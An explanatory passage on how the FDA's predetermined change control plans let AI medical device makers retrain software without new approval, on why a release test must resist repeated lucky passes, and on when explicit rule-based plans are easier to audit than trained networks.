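Developers may want to retrain a learned system as new data arrives, which raises the question of whether each retraining needs a new approval. In the United States, a medical device manufacturer can ask the regulator, the FDA, to approve specified future changes along with the device. The FDA calls this a predetermined change control plan. It authorised one in 2020 for software that guides users through heart ultrasound scans, and Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022.

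Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, the manufacturer of an AI device uses the plan to describe the intended changes, explain how it will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. It can then release an update that follows the plan without making a new submission, but a change outside the plan may need a new submission.

For example, a regulator might let a company retrain its stroke-detection software on images from new scanners, under a plan that requires each new version to find at least 90 percent of the strokes in a test set. In effect, the regulator approves a contingency branch in which passing the test allows the company to release a policy that did not exist at the time of approval.

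The test therefore has to be hard to pass by luck. If an inadequate version has a 5 percent chance of passing and the company tries 20 such versions on independent tests, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. A regulator can reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts or requiring a second test on new data.

By the end of 2024, the FDA had listed more than 1,000 authorised AI devices, but only a small minority had such a plan. Most of the devices predated the guidance, so we can't infer from the low number that manufacturers dislike the arrangement.

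### When a readable plan is worth having

Explicit plans lose some of their advantage as they grow. An approver who receives thousands of branches will have to rely on tests and checking programs, as she would with a network. A policy may also do better in situations between the cases its designers considered. ACAS X allows for uncertain sensors and slow pilots throughout its table, and it gives far fewer unnecessary alerts than TCAS.

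An approver can look up a particular trigger in an explicit plan, object to the action and change it. She may have to check how the change affects other branches, as TCAS's engineers do, but she can see what she has altered. Retraining a network to correct one answer can change others without anyone noticing. With an explicit plan, investigators can also compare what the executor did with the approved instruction after an accident.

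The choice depends heavily on how much data the approver has. Collision avoidance involves a few measurable quantities and well-understood motion, and researchers could simulate millions of encounters from months of radar tracks. The engineer has only a log of twenty stoppages. Even if the tablet handled all twenty correctly, its failure rate could still be about 15 percent, so she would learn more by reading the three lines on her sheet.
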